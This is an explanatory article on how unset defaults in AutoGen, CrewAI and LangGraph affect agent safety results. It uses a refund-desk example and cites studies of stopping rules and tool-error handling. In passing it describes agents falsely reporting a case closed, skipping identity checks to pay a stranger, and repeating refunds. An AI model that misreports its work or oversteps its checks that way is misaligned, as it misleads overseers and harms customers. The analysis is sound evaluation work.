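# Default settings in multi-agent frameworks and their effect on safety results

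## What does an orchestration framework decide when the developer does not?

An orchestration framework is a software library that runs one or more language-model agents and passes messages, tool calls and control between them. A language model only turns text into text, so refunding a ticket or editing a file also takes code that sends the model the task, reads its output, carries out the action specified there and sends back the result. Frameworks supply that code so developers don't have to write it themselves. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 open-source frameworks on the code-hosting site GitHub.

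AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph are three of the best-known orchestration frameworks. With any of them, a developer can build a working team of agents in a few dozen lines of code, largely by leaving things unspecified. The framework supplies a default for whatever the developer doesn't set, such as how long the team may run or what happens if a payment system times out. Several of these defaults can affect safety. A researcher who measures how often a team of agents breaks a rule is measuring the model and the defaults together, and someone who reads only the published number can't separate their effects.

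### The agent loop

All three products automate the same cycle. The program sends a model the task, some instructions and a list of tools, which are ordinary functions, such as one that looks up a booking. The model returns either an answer or a structured request to call a tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until some rule ends it. AG2, an open-source project descended from AutoGen, describes its own loop in much the same way.

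In this cycle, the model only emits text, and software acts on it. The software also selects or writes the text the model receives about what happened next. If a booking system crashes, the model receives whatever the software puts in place of the result. The conversation grows with every pass, while the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in during one call, stays the same size. All the software around a model that turns its outputs into actions is usually called the "harness", and a framework supplies part or all of it.

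An agent is a model with its own instructions and tools. Software that joins several agents into one system has to determine which agent acts next and what each agent can read. The agents can take turns in a fixed order, a central component can pick the next agent, or the developer can specify the route in advance. Handoffs, in which one agent passes control or a subtask to another, are also common. In AutoGen's Swarm teams, according to Microsoft's documentation, a handoff is a tool call. The model requests a function with a name like "transfer to flights refunder", and the next model call uses the refunder's instructions with the same shared messages.

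### AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph

AutoGen runs a task as a conversation among agents. It began at Microsoft Research, and AG2 dates AutoGen's first public preview to September 2023. The developer gives a task to a team of agents, which exchange messages until a termination condition ends the run. Microsoft's *Teams* guide describes several preset teams, which differ mainly in how the next speaker is chosen.

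The name "AutoGen" now covers more than one product. AG2 split off from the original code in November 2024, led by the original creators, according to AG2. Microsoft released a heavily rewritten version 0.4 in January 2025 and later combined ideas from AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another of its libraries, in the Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 of that framework on April 3, and elsewhere Microsoft calls it the "direct successor" to both older libraries. AutoGen itself is in maintenance mode, and according to the project description of Microsoft's *AutoGen*, it will get no new features and its community now manages it. VentureBeat had earlier quoted a Microsoft promise of continued bug fixes and security patches. The package page for Microsoft's *AutoGen AgentChat* (2025), the high-level part of the library, lists version 0.7.5, from September 30, 2025, as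 the latest release.

AG2 was also redesigned in version 1.0, which replaced the group chats inherited from AutoGen with a new agent class and a network of channels. The project has since reached version 1.3.4. The older code is now AG2 Classic, which receives only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*. "AutoGen" in a paper could therefore refer to Microsoft's original code, the 0.4 rewrite or the AG2 branch, and a reader cannot assume that they behave alike. Microsoft warns in its migration guide that even its own successor to AutoGen differs from it in how many rounds of tool calls an agent makes when the developer sets no number.

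In CrewAI, a developer defines agents, gives them tasks and groups them into a crew. According to CrewAI's *Agents* guide, each agent needs only a role, a goal and a backstory. Another 25 attributes are optional, including the choice of language model. CrewAI has deprecated its built-in code execution and removed the tool behind it.

LangGraph, from the company LangChain, represents a system as a graph. LangChain's *Graph API overview* lists three parts: a shared state, nodes (functions that read the state, do some work and return updates) and edges, which determine which node runs next. A node may call a model or run ordinary code. Execution moves in discrete steps, and the run ends when every node is inactive and no messages remain in transit. LangChain explicitly supports loops, including the agent loop, so Wang and colleagues are mistaken in describing LangGraph as an acyclic graph, one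 in which no path returns to an earlier node. LangGraph leaves the route to the developer more than AutoGen or CrewAI does, but specifying the route does not determine what happens when a node fails. Unlike AutoGen, LangGraph has no announced successor, and LangChain continues to document it as a current product.

Among 1,575 agent projects that Wang and colleagues collected up to July 2025, LangGraph appeared in 26, AutoGen in 22 and CrewAI in 19, so none of the three dominates. Of the most-starred quarter of the projects, 96% combined two or more agent-related frameworks. Such a system can inherit two sets of built-in behaviour.

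### Defaults, and what makes one hidden

A default is the value or behaviour a framework applies when the developer sets nothing. Vendors present defaults as a convenience, as when Microsoft advertises AgentChat's "intuitive defaults". They are convenient, since few people would want to fill in 25 attributes before a first test. A default can also be the absence of a restriction, such as when a framework has no step limit until someone adds one.

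Five settings matter for what follows:

- Termination: the rule that ends a run, such as a step limit, a keyword or the absence of further tool calls.
- Retry: whether the framework repeats a failed model call, tool call, step or whole task.
- Tool-error handling: what the agent is told when an action it requested fails, whether through a timeout, a refusal of permission or a crash.
- Truncation: whether, and by what fixed rule, the framework drops part of a long conversation so that the rest fits the context window.
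- Summarization: whether the framework instead replaces part of the conversation with a shorter text written by a model.

Termination, at least, is a familiar problem. Wang and colleagues sorted 8,710 developer discussions on GitHub by the problem they raised, and termination accounted for a large share, which the paper gives as 25.6% in one place and 21.63% in another. These figures show how often developers write about the problem, not how often runs go wrong.

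A hidden default is one that affects a result but does not appear in the report of that result, even if the vendor has documented it. CrewAI, for example, publishes a table that covers the iteration limit, the number of retries after an error and the treatment of conversations that outgrow the context window. If a paper reports only that its agents ran in CrewAI, which model they used and what the prompts were, any of those three settings that affected the outcome is a hidden default. A reader could look them up if the paper gives the version, which is necessary because a vendor's website describes the current software and the experiment may be two years old. If the vendor has not documented a default, the reader has to check the source code.

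This definition includes only defaults that affect the result. If every run finishes in four steps, any reasonable step limit gives the same result, and readers lose nothing if the paper omits it. But researchers who never varied the setting usually cannot tell whether it affected their results.

### A refund desk with nothing set

Microsoft's AutoGen documentation includes a small customer-service example that is a useful test case. One agent, the travel agent, receives the customer. The other, the flights refunder, has one tool, which refunds a flight. Each has a few lines of instructions and a list of the parties it may hand off to. In the printed trace, the customer asks for a refund, and the travel agent hands off to the refunder, which asks for a flight number. The customer supplies 507811, the tool returns "Flight 507811 refunded", and the travel agent confirms the refund and ends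 its message with the word TERMINATE. The exchange takes six model calls.

Microsoft's code sets one of the five settings above, telling the team to stop at a handoff to the customer or at the word TERMINATE. Suppose a developer deletes that line and adds an instruction that the refunder must pay nothing until the customer has proved their identity. This rule is realistic, since a similar refund example from AG2 (2024) tracks whether the system has verified the customer and approved the refund. The desk then has a model, instructions, a tool and permitted handoffs, but no optional settings. The following example traces one request through it.

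1. The first model call goes out, and the model provider rejects it because of heavy traffic. The framework either repeats the call or lets the run fail. This is a retry decision, and it comes before any agent has produced a word.
2. The travel agent's model requests a handoff. The framework switches agents, writes the message that records the switch, and determines how much of the earlier conversation the refunder receives. In a Swarm team the refunder gets the shared messages; a different design might pass along only a task description. If the model requests several handoffs at once, Microsoft warns of "unexpected behavior" unless the developer has turned parallel tool calls off.
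3. The refunder sends a message that asks for a flight number and proof of identity. The message contains no tool call. Has the agent finished, or is it waiting? The termination rule settles that, and depending on the rule the run ends here, pauses for the customer or goes on to another model call with no customer reply in it.
4. The customer replies, the refunder calls the refund tool, and the payment system times out. The framework either converts the error into text for the model or lets the error end the run. If it produces text, the wording matters. A report of a timeout leaves open whether the money moved, whereas a bare "refund failed" suggests that it did not.
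5. Something may now repeat the refund call. It could be the framework, acting automatically, or the agent, whose model has just received the error text. If the payment had in fact gone through before the timeout, the customer gets paid twice.
6. The customer disputes the identity check at length. In Microsoft's short trace the text sent to the model already grows from 119 tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the first call to 303 on the fifth. In a long dispute the conversation may outgrow the context window, and the framework then drops old messages, replaces them with a summary or stops with an error. If the record of a failed identity check was in the part that disappeared, the refunder carries on without it.
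7. The travel agent confirms the refund and writes TERMINATE, as its instructions require. With the developer's stopping rule gone, that word has an effect only if the framework itself looks for it. Otherwise the run can continue, with a refund tool still within reach.

The developer wrote no code for any of these seven points, so moving the same instructions and tool to another framework could change what happens at each one.

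### Failed runs and harmful runs

The failure rate is the share of runs that do not complete the task correctly. The harm rate is the share of runs in which the system takes an action that breaks a stated safety rule or causes damage. The refund desk shows how the two rates can diverge, even though a well-built system should score low on both.

If the payment system rejects the call at point 4 and the run crashes, the run has failed because the customer has no refund. It adds nothing to the harm rate, since no money has moved and the desk has broken no rule. A different problem arises when a stranger requests a refund using someone else's flight number. The refund tool in Microsoft's sample accepts a flight number and checks nothing else, which is reasonable for a demonstration. If the refunder's model skips the identity check, the stranger's run looks like the successful trace, including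 the polite confirmation at the end. A tester who checks only whether the refund went through will record a success, but one who counts the identity rule as part of the task will record both a failure and a harm, so a study has to state which kind of check it used. A run is clearly both a failure and a harm if the desk pays the stranger and then crashes.

A hypothetical example shows how one setting can lower the failure rate while raising the harm rate. Suppose a refund desk handles 100 runs, 30 crash before any payment, and one in ten of the 70 completed runs pays someone whose identity the desk never checked. If the tester counts a run as failed only when the refund doesn't go through, the failure rate is 30% and the harm rate is 7%. If the framework retries the crashed calls so that 90 runs complete, with the same one in ten paying the wrong person, the failure rate drops to 10% and the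 harm rate rises to 9%. The harm rate among completed runs is still 10%, so the overall rate rises only because more runs finish. By the same arithmetic, a desk that crashed on every first message would have a harm rate of zero, which would not show that it was safe.

Both rates also depend on what the tester counts as one run. In Microsoft's trace, the framework stopped once when the refunder handed off to the customer for the flight number and again at the word TERMINATE. It printed a separate summary each time. A tester who counted every stop as the end of a run would record one failure and one success for a single customer who got the refund.

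## When does a run stop if nobody has said when?

The model signals that the work is done by using a keyword or replying without a tool call. A limit on steps, time or money is ordinary code and matters only when that signal doesn't come. Once Microsoft's stopping line is deleted, the refund desk has only the stopping conditions its framework supplies, and these differ greatly among the three frameworks.

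### LangGraph's recursion limit

A LangGraph run normally ends when no node has anything left to do. LangGraph also has a recursion limit, which caps the number of super-steps, or rounds of execution, in one run. LangChain explains that nodes running in parallel share a super-step, while nodes running one after another each use their own. When a run exceeds the limit, LangGraph raises a GraphRecursionError, so the program that started the run receives an error instead of a result. The limit is meant to prevent infinite loops, according to LangChain's reference entry, *GraphRecursionError*.

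Super-steps are a loose measure of how much the agents have done. In a loop of two nodes, 25 super-steps are 25 node executions, but if the graph sends work to ten nodes at once, all ten together use one super-step. The limit stops a graph that keeps looping between nodes, but it can't interrupt a node that calls a model fifty times inside an ordinary Python loop, because the count doesn't change until the node finishes.

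LangChain's JavaScript documentation gives the default recursion limit as 25. The evidence for Python also points to 25 but is less direct. LangChain's *recursion_limit* entry lists 25 for langchain-core, a library underneath LangGraph, and LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* entry describes 25 as LangGraph's default ceiling. A reply in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes LangGraph source code that falls back to 25 if an environment variable is missing, though any release could change that code. LangChain's help page for the error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, shows developers how to raise the limit to 1,000, which would let a stuck loop run forty times as long.

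Setting the limit doesn't guarantee that it applies. In the LangChain forum thread *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a developer, rkauf, reported that a limit of 100 worked locally but the deployed application still stopped at 25, and that the environment variable didn't help. A researcher with the same problem could in good faith report the wrong limit.

The caller can also lose whatever the agents had produced before the exception. Another forum user, nirgi, found in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* that the call doesn't return the intermediate state once LangGraph raises the exception. An older guide, LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, adds a counter of remaining steps to the shared state so that the graph can return a result before it reaches the limit. A developer can also attach a checkpointer, which saves the state after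 each super-step. Neither is set up by default, and both take extra code.

### CrewAI's best answer

CrewAI limits the number of iterations per agent rather than for the whole crew. The documented default for this limit, max_iter, is 20, after which the agent "must provide its best answer", in CrewAI's words. A separate time limit applies only if the developer sets one. Five agents with one task each could therefore use 100 iterations without any agent exceeding its limit. CrewAI evidently doesn't consider 20 enough for every task, since its sample code raises the limit to 30 for complex planning and to 50 for analyzing large documents.

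The optional "reasoning" feature, which makes the agent write a plan before it starts the task, has a much looser default. Unless the developer limits the number of planning attempts, the agent "will try until ready". Turning on this one setting can therefore add a loop that max_iter, as documented, doesn't obviously cover.

The forced answer is useful for a chatbot that has to reply with something, but it causes a problem in a safety test because it appears in the same place and form as an answer given after the work is finished. CrewAI's description of the setting mentions no flag distinguishing the two. A tester who counts every run that returns an answer as completed will include runs that ended in a forced answer.

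### AutoGen has no limit, and AG2 has several

In the rewritten AutoGen (version 0.4 and later), a team accepts a termination condition and a maximum number of turns, but neither is set by default. According to Microsoft's AgentChat reference, a group chat without a termination condition runs indefinitely. AutoGen therefore has no default team-level limit comparable to LangGraph's 25 super-steps or CrewAI's 20 iterations.

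A developer would normally add a keyword condition, which ends the run when a chosen word appears in a message, or a message-count condition. AutoGen lets developers combine the two so that the run ends when either is met. A keyword condition can end the run by mistake if the word appears in a sentence about something else, including the user's task description, unless the developer restricts the condition to particular agents. The message count includes the task message. AutoGen checks these conditions only after an agent has completed its response, so they cannot interrupt an agent partway through a series of tool calls.

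AutoGen does limit an agent's work within each turn. By default, its standard assistant makes one round of tool calls per turn, then passes the result on as its reply. This doesn't limit the length of the run, because the team can keep giving that agent more turns.

In a Swarm team, the design used in Microsoft's refund example, the current agent keeps taking turns until it hands off. If the refunder asks for proof of identity in plain text without handing off to the customer, the framework calls its model again. The model may repeat the question, or it may write as if the proof had arrived, with the refund tool still available.

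In AG2 Classic, which preserves the original AutoGen design, the basic agent class allows 100 consecutive automatic replies and the group chat allows ten rounds. The basic class also asks for human input by default when a message signals termination or the agent reaches its reply limit. This lets a developer at the console decide whether to continue, but it can leave an unattended run on a server waiting. By default, the library's ready-made assistant never asks for human input, while its user proxy, an agent that stands in for a person, always does. If a paper reports only "AutoGen", the experiment may therefore have used a team with no limit, a chat that stops after ten rounds or one that waits for human input.

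### A refund case that never closes

Suppose an airline owes a customer refunds on three flights. A refunder agent has the refund tool and writes a closing note, which a checker agent must approve. The developer has told the refunder to deduct a booking fee and the checker to reject any note that includes a deduction. The refunder refunds two of the flights in its first two turns. From then on, the agents argue about the note.

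In AutoGen, if the agents take turns and there is no termination condition, the argument continues until the model provider rejects a call, the conversation outgrows the context window or a person interrupts it. Each turn requires another model call. Until the run stops, the customer has two refunds, a third outstanding and no message from anyone. The refunder can still pay at any turn, and it might refund a flight a second time to resolve the disagreement.

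In LangGraph, the same two agents form a cycle of two nodes. With a limit of 25, the refunder runs 13 times and the checker 12 times before the exception. The exception indicates to the calling program that the graph ran out of steps, but not that two payments went through. Without a checkpointer, the conversation that recorded those payments may be gone. The payment system still has a record, but if an operator sees only the error and restarts the case, the new run starts without any information about the old refunds.

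By default, a CrewAI agent cannot delegate work to another, so this argument can happen only if the developer allows the checker to send the note back. After 20 iterations, the checker must give its best answer. That answer may describe the disagreement accurately, or it may wrongly state that the case is closed and all refunds are complete. Either way, the crew has an answer to pass on to its next task, while the third flight remains unpaid.

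The agents reached the same deadlock in all three runs, with the same two payments made, but a tester who looks only at how each run ended would record three different outcomes. LangGraph's exception looks like a failure, and CrewAI's answer may look like a success. AutoGen's run has no outcome until the tester's own time limit cuts it off. The tester would have to check the payment records against the customer's claim to see that the same thing happened each time.

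### Stopping on the model's word

Most runs end before reaching any limit, because the model generates a signal that makes the software stop. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined what ends a run in 17 widely used frameworks. They chose the frameworks for breadth rather than at random, and recorded a source and a quotation for each. In 13 frameworks, a run normally ends when the model generates such a signal. In three, it ends based on the framework's own record of the task or a counter. The remaining framework, CrewAI, is unclassified because its documentation gives the iteration cap but no rule for normal completion.

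Some frameworks end a run when a particular word appears in the text. Others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent toolkits, treat a reply without tool calls as final. Others give the model a special tool for declaring the task finished. LangGraph can be classified in two ways, since a developer can write the routing as code, while its ready-made agent stops when the model requests no more tools. Wang, Wang and Wu place AutoGen among the keyword frameworks because its tutorials use a keyword. Developers typically do the same, but by default an AutoGen team doesn't look for any word.

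Treating a reply without a tool call as completion can also make the records misleading. The survey examined the source code of five further systems, including the coding agent OpenHands. When its model replies with text and no tool call, OpenHands marks the run as finished, a status defined as the agent having completed the task. OpenHands has a separate status for a stuck agent, but a text-only reply halfway through the task doesn't trigger it.

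Wang, Wang and Wu tested how accurately models report their progress on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated customer. They told each model to end its messages with a tag for the stage the task had reached, and compared the tag with the true state of the environment. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at most 11.5% of the time once work was under way. Their wrong tags mostly named an earlier stage. After the researchers removed some extra formatting from its replies, GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48.1% of the time after the task was complete, when it often reported that work remained. If a framework used these tags to decide when to stop, a run with GPT-6 Astra could continue past the end of the task with its tools still available. The researchers added the tags for the experiment, though, so these error rates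 don't carry over directly to the signals that frameworks use.

The same work tests stopping rules more directly. Eight models attempted 12 scripted tasks, six times each, under several configurations. Every task had two steps, such as creating an event and sending the invitations, and the researchers judged success from the state of the environment.

- Where a reply without a tool call handed control back to the user, 53.8% of runs completed the task. Another 45.5% stalled, because the model spoke at a point where it should have acted and the simulated user had nothing to add.
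- Where the model also had to end its replies with a stage marker, 40.8% succeeded. A missing marker ended 22.7% of runs, and a false claim of completion ended 1.6%.
- Where the software tracked the task itself and told the model to continue if work remained, 81.1% succeeded with one wording of that message and 40.8% with another.

The marker version came with extra instructions, so its lower score can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone. Results also varied by model. Removing the marker and its instructions raised one model's success rate by 68 points and lowered another's by 25.

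The more successful of the two messages told the model to go ahead with the information it had and use defaults for the rest. That is sensible when the missing detail is the length of a meeting, but at a refund desk where the missing detail is proof of identity, the same message could lead the model to pay a stranger. The experiment measured completed tasks, not rule violations, so it doesn't show how often that would happen. It does show that a model sometimes stalls because it is waiting for permission, and a framework that pushes past every stall would override those waits as well as fix the failures.

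### Loops in published code

An earlier taxonomy, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), covers both stopping too late and stopping too early. It sorts failures in the execution records of multi-agent systems into 14 types, three of which bear directly on termination: repeating steps, being unaware of the conditions for stopping, and ending prematurely. In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that step repetition was the most frequent of the 14, but object that it is only a symptom. The objection is fair, because an agent may repeat a step when the model has lost track, the instructions conflict or an error message is unhelpful. In each case, the framework's limit determines how many repetitions follow.

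In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for missing limits in code. They define an infinite agentic loop as a path that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective bound. The bound has to cover the loop itself, so a cap on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. A condition that depends on the model's output doesn't count either, since the output may never meet it.

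The researchers collected 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub, each with at least one star and built with one or more of eight frameworks. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads source code without running it. It reconstructs the possible loops, including those that exist only through framework features such as handoffs, then checks whether a limit covers each one. It found 340 candidates for loops without a limit. A language model filtered these down to 74, and two of the researchers reviewed them by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

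LangGraph accounts for 23 of the 68 findings, AutoGen for 22 and CrewAI for four. These counts aren't enough to rank the frameworks, because Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the scanned projects used each one. LangGraph and AutoGen may account for 45 of the 68 findings simply because far more projects used them. The framework labels are also broad. The paper lists its AutoGen findings under AgentChat, the rewritten library, but several of the functions it names belong to the original design, which has its own reply limits.

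Every LangGraph run has a recursion limit, and Hou and colleagues count a framework's default limit as a bound, so the LangGraph figure is puzzling at first. One of their examples suggests an explanation. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, a function calls the model inside a loop with no cap. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. Inside a LangGraph node, that entire loop would run within one super-step, so the recursion limit would not stop it.

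The most common pattern was retries without a cap (17 findings), followed by tool-call loops (16) and multi-agent conversations without a turn limit (14). The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 findings could run up model costs and tie up the model service, and that 19 could fill the context window. An attacker might also trigger such a loop deliberately with a document or request that keeps the agent busy. AgentFence, a security test of agent frameworks, includes runaway-cost attacks.

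The study doesn't show how often these loops fail to stop in practice, because the researchers didn't execute them. Most would be harmless with a model that reliably stops requesting tools. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this is not an incident rate or a reliable count of vulnerable projects. The language-model filter was unstable, and two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. IAL-Scan also missed seven loops that were found by checking alerts from other methods. The study does establish that developers publish applications with loops that end only if the model stops requesting tools, even when they use frameworks that offer limits.

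Reports of actual incidents are harder to interpret. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 bug reports from 13 frameworks and made "stalled and runaway workflows" one of their six categories. Their main example is a multi-agent run that cost $47,000 when a bounded one should have cost under $50. They illustrate it with a LangGraph program in which an analysis node and a verification node call each other in a loop. They are right that the graph has no exit, but their account omits LangGraph's default limit of 25 super-steps, which would stop the printed program with a recursion error. LangChain's help page shows almost the same two-node cycle as a typical cause of that error. Each of the 25 super-steps would have to cost about $1,900 to reach the reported bill, so either someone had raised the limit or the incident involved something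 that the printed code leaves out.

### Is a low limit simply safer?

One response is to set every limit low. An agent limited to five steps cannot make fifty payments, and the bill for a runaway run stays small. The measured harm rate will often fall too, as it does when runs crash early.

A step limit caps the amount of work without regard to its order. Agents often act first and check afterwards. They open temporary access and then revoke it, or move money and then reconcile the accounts. If the limit falls between the two, the run ends without the safeguard, and the action stands. In the refund dispute, whether the last payment gets checked depends on whether the limit is 24 or 25 super-steps, which nobody choosing between them would expect. The refunder goes first, so with a limit of 25 it also goes last, and the checker never sees what it did on its thirteenth turn. With a limit of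 24, the checker would have the final turn.

None of the studies above varies the limit and counts the resulting harm. The nearest evidence is the marker configuration tested by Wang, Wang and Wu, which ended many runs early. Those runs typically stopped while the agent was still clarifying the request, so the work was usually not done at all rather than left half done. That gives some support to low limits, but the tasks had only two steps, and a longer task has more points at which an interruption leaves something unfinished. LangChain also warns that complex graphs may reach the default limit without any fault in them.

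A developer can avoid much of the conflict by keeping some steps in reserve. In LangGraph, the developer can use the count of remaining steps to route a run to a clean-up node before it reaches the limit, for instance to revoke access and list the payments already made. An AutoGen team keeps its conversation after a message limit ends the run, so the calling program can start a short second run to clean up. CrewAI's forced answer is less useful here, because an agent can write that it has revoked access without having done so. For an irreversible action, a cap on the action itself is more precise than any of these. A refund tool that blocks a second payment for the same flight protects the customer's account however long the run lasts, and the checker can still take as many turns as it needs.

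## What is an agent told when a tool fails?

A failed tool call can end a run, just as a step limit can. If the framework lets the run continue, the model may receive the raw error ("HTTP 403: token required"), a rewritten message ("The payment system does not allow this refund") or a message with no useful detail ("An error occurred").

Microsoft's newer libraries have examples of the last two. The *exception handling* sample for the Microsoft Agent Framework replaces a data service's timeout with a friendlier message. *FunctionResultContent Class*, in Microsoft's .NET documentation, describes a result field that may contain only a generic error, while a separate field holds the original error. A model that receives only the generic text can't distinguish a timeout from a denial.

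### LangGraph's default has changed

In LangGraph, a component called ToolNode runs the tools, and its handle_tool_errors setting determines what happens when one fails. By default, according to LangChain's *ToolNode* reference entry, ToolNode sends the model a description of the mistake if the model supplied invalid arguments, but raises the error again if the tool fails while running. Raising the error again ends the run unless other code catches it. A developer can instead set ToolNode to return every error to the model, return only certain types, substitute a fixed sentence or return none.

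Earlier versions returned every error to the model as a message. Tessl's *tool execution*, a third-party guide to an older release, lists the setting for this, True, as the default. The change appears in LangChain's *release notes* (2025) for a pre-release of its version 1.0 agent library, dated August 27 and labelled as containing breaking changes. LangChain explained that asking the model to retry after a network fault or a developer's bug could produce a loop. The JavaScript version may behave differently, since LangChain described that version's default in September 2025 as "soft-handling".

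The wording of the old message matters too. An unofficial Rust port of LangGraph, *langgraph-prebuilt 0.2.3*, has a template for execution errors that ends "Please fix the error and try again", whatever the error was. The port probably copied this from LangGraph. If so, a refunder that had just been denied permission would have been told to try again.

Two papers that both report using LangGraph could therefore describe different systems. In one, the model can try again after a denied refund, while in the other, the run ends and the tester records a failure and no harm. Some tutorials still describe the old default. Brain Drip, for example, states that ToolNode catches all exceptions (the signals a program raises when something fails) by default.

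Add-ons can also change what happens when a tool fails. LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* lets the developer choose which execution errors the model sees, and the rest still halt the run. When the retry add-on in LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* guide runs out of attempts, it returns the error to the model by default, so a developer who wanted only retries also gets a run that continues after the failure.

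All of these settings depend on the tool raising an exception. Many tools catch their own exceptions and return a sentence about the failure, which the framework treats as an ordinary result. GitLab's *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis* describes this problem in GitLab's own agent software, which searches tool output for set phrases and misses failures worded differently. A tool that runs shell commands can also hide failures, because the tool may run without error while the script it launched crashes.

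### AutoGen and CrewAI

AutoGen's default is harder to establish. In the GitHub feature request *Improved tool documentation, explicit field for error, and error filtering* (2025), a user complained that the documentation covered only tools that work. The user asked for a field that marks a result as an error, and an option to catch some errors while stopping on others. The request for that option implies that AutoGen caught every error at the time.

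When AutoGen catches a tool error, the refunder agent sends the error text to the team as its message, because the standard assistant returns tool results as its reply. By default, it doesn't call the model again first, according to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._assistant_agent* (version 0.4.6). The refunder's model can respond to the error only on the agent's next turn, and another agent may speak before then. If the assistant is working alone, the error text can end up as its final answer.

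The beta version of AG2 reports a failed tool call to the agent as an ordinary tool message. In AG2's *ToolErrorEvent*, that message contains a role, an identifier and the content, with no separate error flag. Stopping on a particular error takes extra code. AG2's *throw exception for specific error messages* shows how to search for phrases such as "Incorrect API key provided", though that error concerns access to the model rather than a tool.

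CrewAI's documentation is the vaguest. It advertises "robust error handling mechanisms" for tools and lists a default of two retries "when an error occurs", but neither entry specifies which errors count or what the agent reads afterwards. A forum thread, *How to limit token usage?*, suggests that at least some errors go back to the model. A user whose agent kept calling the same tool quotes the tool output as "I tried reusing the same input, I must stop using this action input." The message is worded like the agent's own thought. The user reports that the agent then called the tool again.

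### Why the kind of error matters

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors by what the agent should do next:

- A transient error, such as a dropped connection or a rate limit, should clear by itself. The agent can repeat the same call if repeating it is safe.
- A fixable error identifies what is wrong with the call, for example an empty field that needs a value. The agent should correct it and call again.
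- An unrecoverable error, such as a permission denial, will not go away whatever the agent changes. The agent should stop and tell the user.
- An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single right response. The path may be wrong, another tool may be able to find the file, or the file may not exist.

A timeout is usually transient when the tool only reads data, but after a payment request another attempt risks a double refund.

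LangGraph's default doesn't follow these divisions. A timeout and a permission denial both occur while the tool is running, so either one ends the run. A flight number in the right format but with one wrong digit also ends the run if the tool raises an exception for it, even though the model could have asked the customer to check the number. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* guide recommends that the system retry transient faults, the model receive errors it can correct, the run pause for the user when only they can help, and the developer's code handle whatever still fails after retries. The developer has to build that routing, though.

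### The same error in different forms

Woo and colleagues tested whether the way an error reaches a model changes what the model does next. Their first study used 60 invented scenarios with six read-only tools, such as flight status and parcel tracking. Each scenario had a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable version, and each version came in four forms, for a total of 720 conversations per model.

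In two of the forms, the error stayed in the tool result. In the other two, a note at the end of the user's message replaced the failed call and described the failure. One form of each pair also included a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed" or "Tell the user what happened." The table shows the percentage of 60 conversations in which each model took the correct next action. The last two models were added later.

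| Model | Transient: plain error | Transient: error plus guidance | Transient: note plus guidance | Unrecoverable: plain error | Unrecoverable: note alone | Unrecoverable: note plus guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 23 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
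| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the plain error, every model except Llama-3.1-8B stopped each time it should have, but these models also seldom retried after a transient error. Qwen3-8B never did, and it corrected only 2% of the fixable errors. It probably stopped after almost any failure, in which case its perfect score on unrecoverable errors doesn't show that it could distinguish them from other errors. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, called a tool again after 98% of the unrecoverable errors.

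Moving the error into a note made the models far more likely to retry, sometimes when they shouldn't. Without guidance, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct stopping fell from 100% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B's fell to 60%. Guidance corrected this in both models but did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which in 55 of 60 conversations kept calling the failed tool until it reached the five-turn limit. Even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again.", Llama stopped in 0 of 60 conversations. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new user message after it.

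A second study compared deleting the failed call with keeping it, using new scenarios and 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in their plain form. Deleting the failed call and adding the note with guidance reduced this to 2%, while keeping the call and putting the same note in a new user message raised it to 100%. A framework that deletes failed calls from the conversation could therefore remove safe behavior the model already had. The choice made little difference for most other models. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the average gap between the two methods was 0.2 points or less.

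The guidance gave the models the correct action, so these scores measure whether a model follows advice about an error, not whether it can diagnose one. The experiment didn't use AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph. Several frameworks and agent toolkits have built-in handlers for tool errors, but Woo and colleagues surveyed them in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any.

The researchers then automated the method with software that recognized errors from their wording and added the new user message. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool faults, this raised the success rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. On another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, it had no measurable effect. The software failed to recognize most of ToolMaze's visible errors, attaching the right guidance to 29.8% of them and none to 66.3%. It misclassified the remaining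 3.9% as transient when they were permanent, and told the model to retry calls that could not work.

### After a refusal

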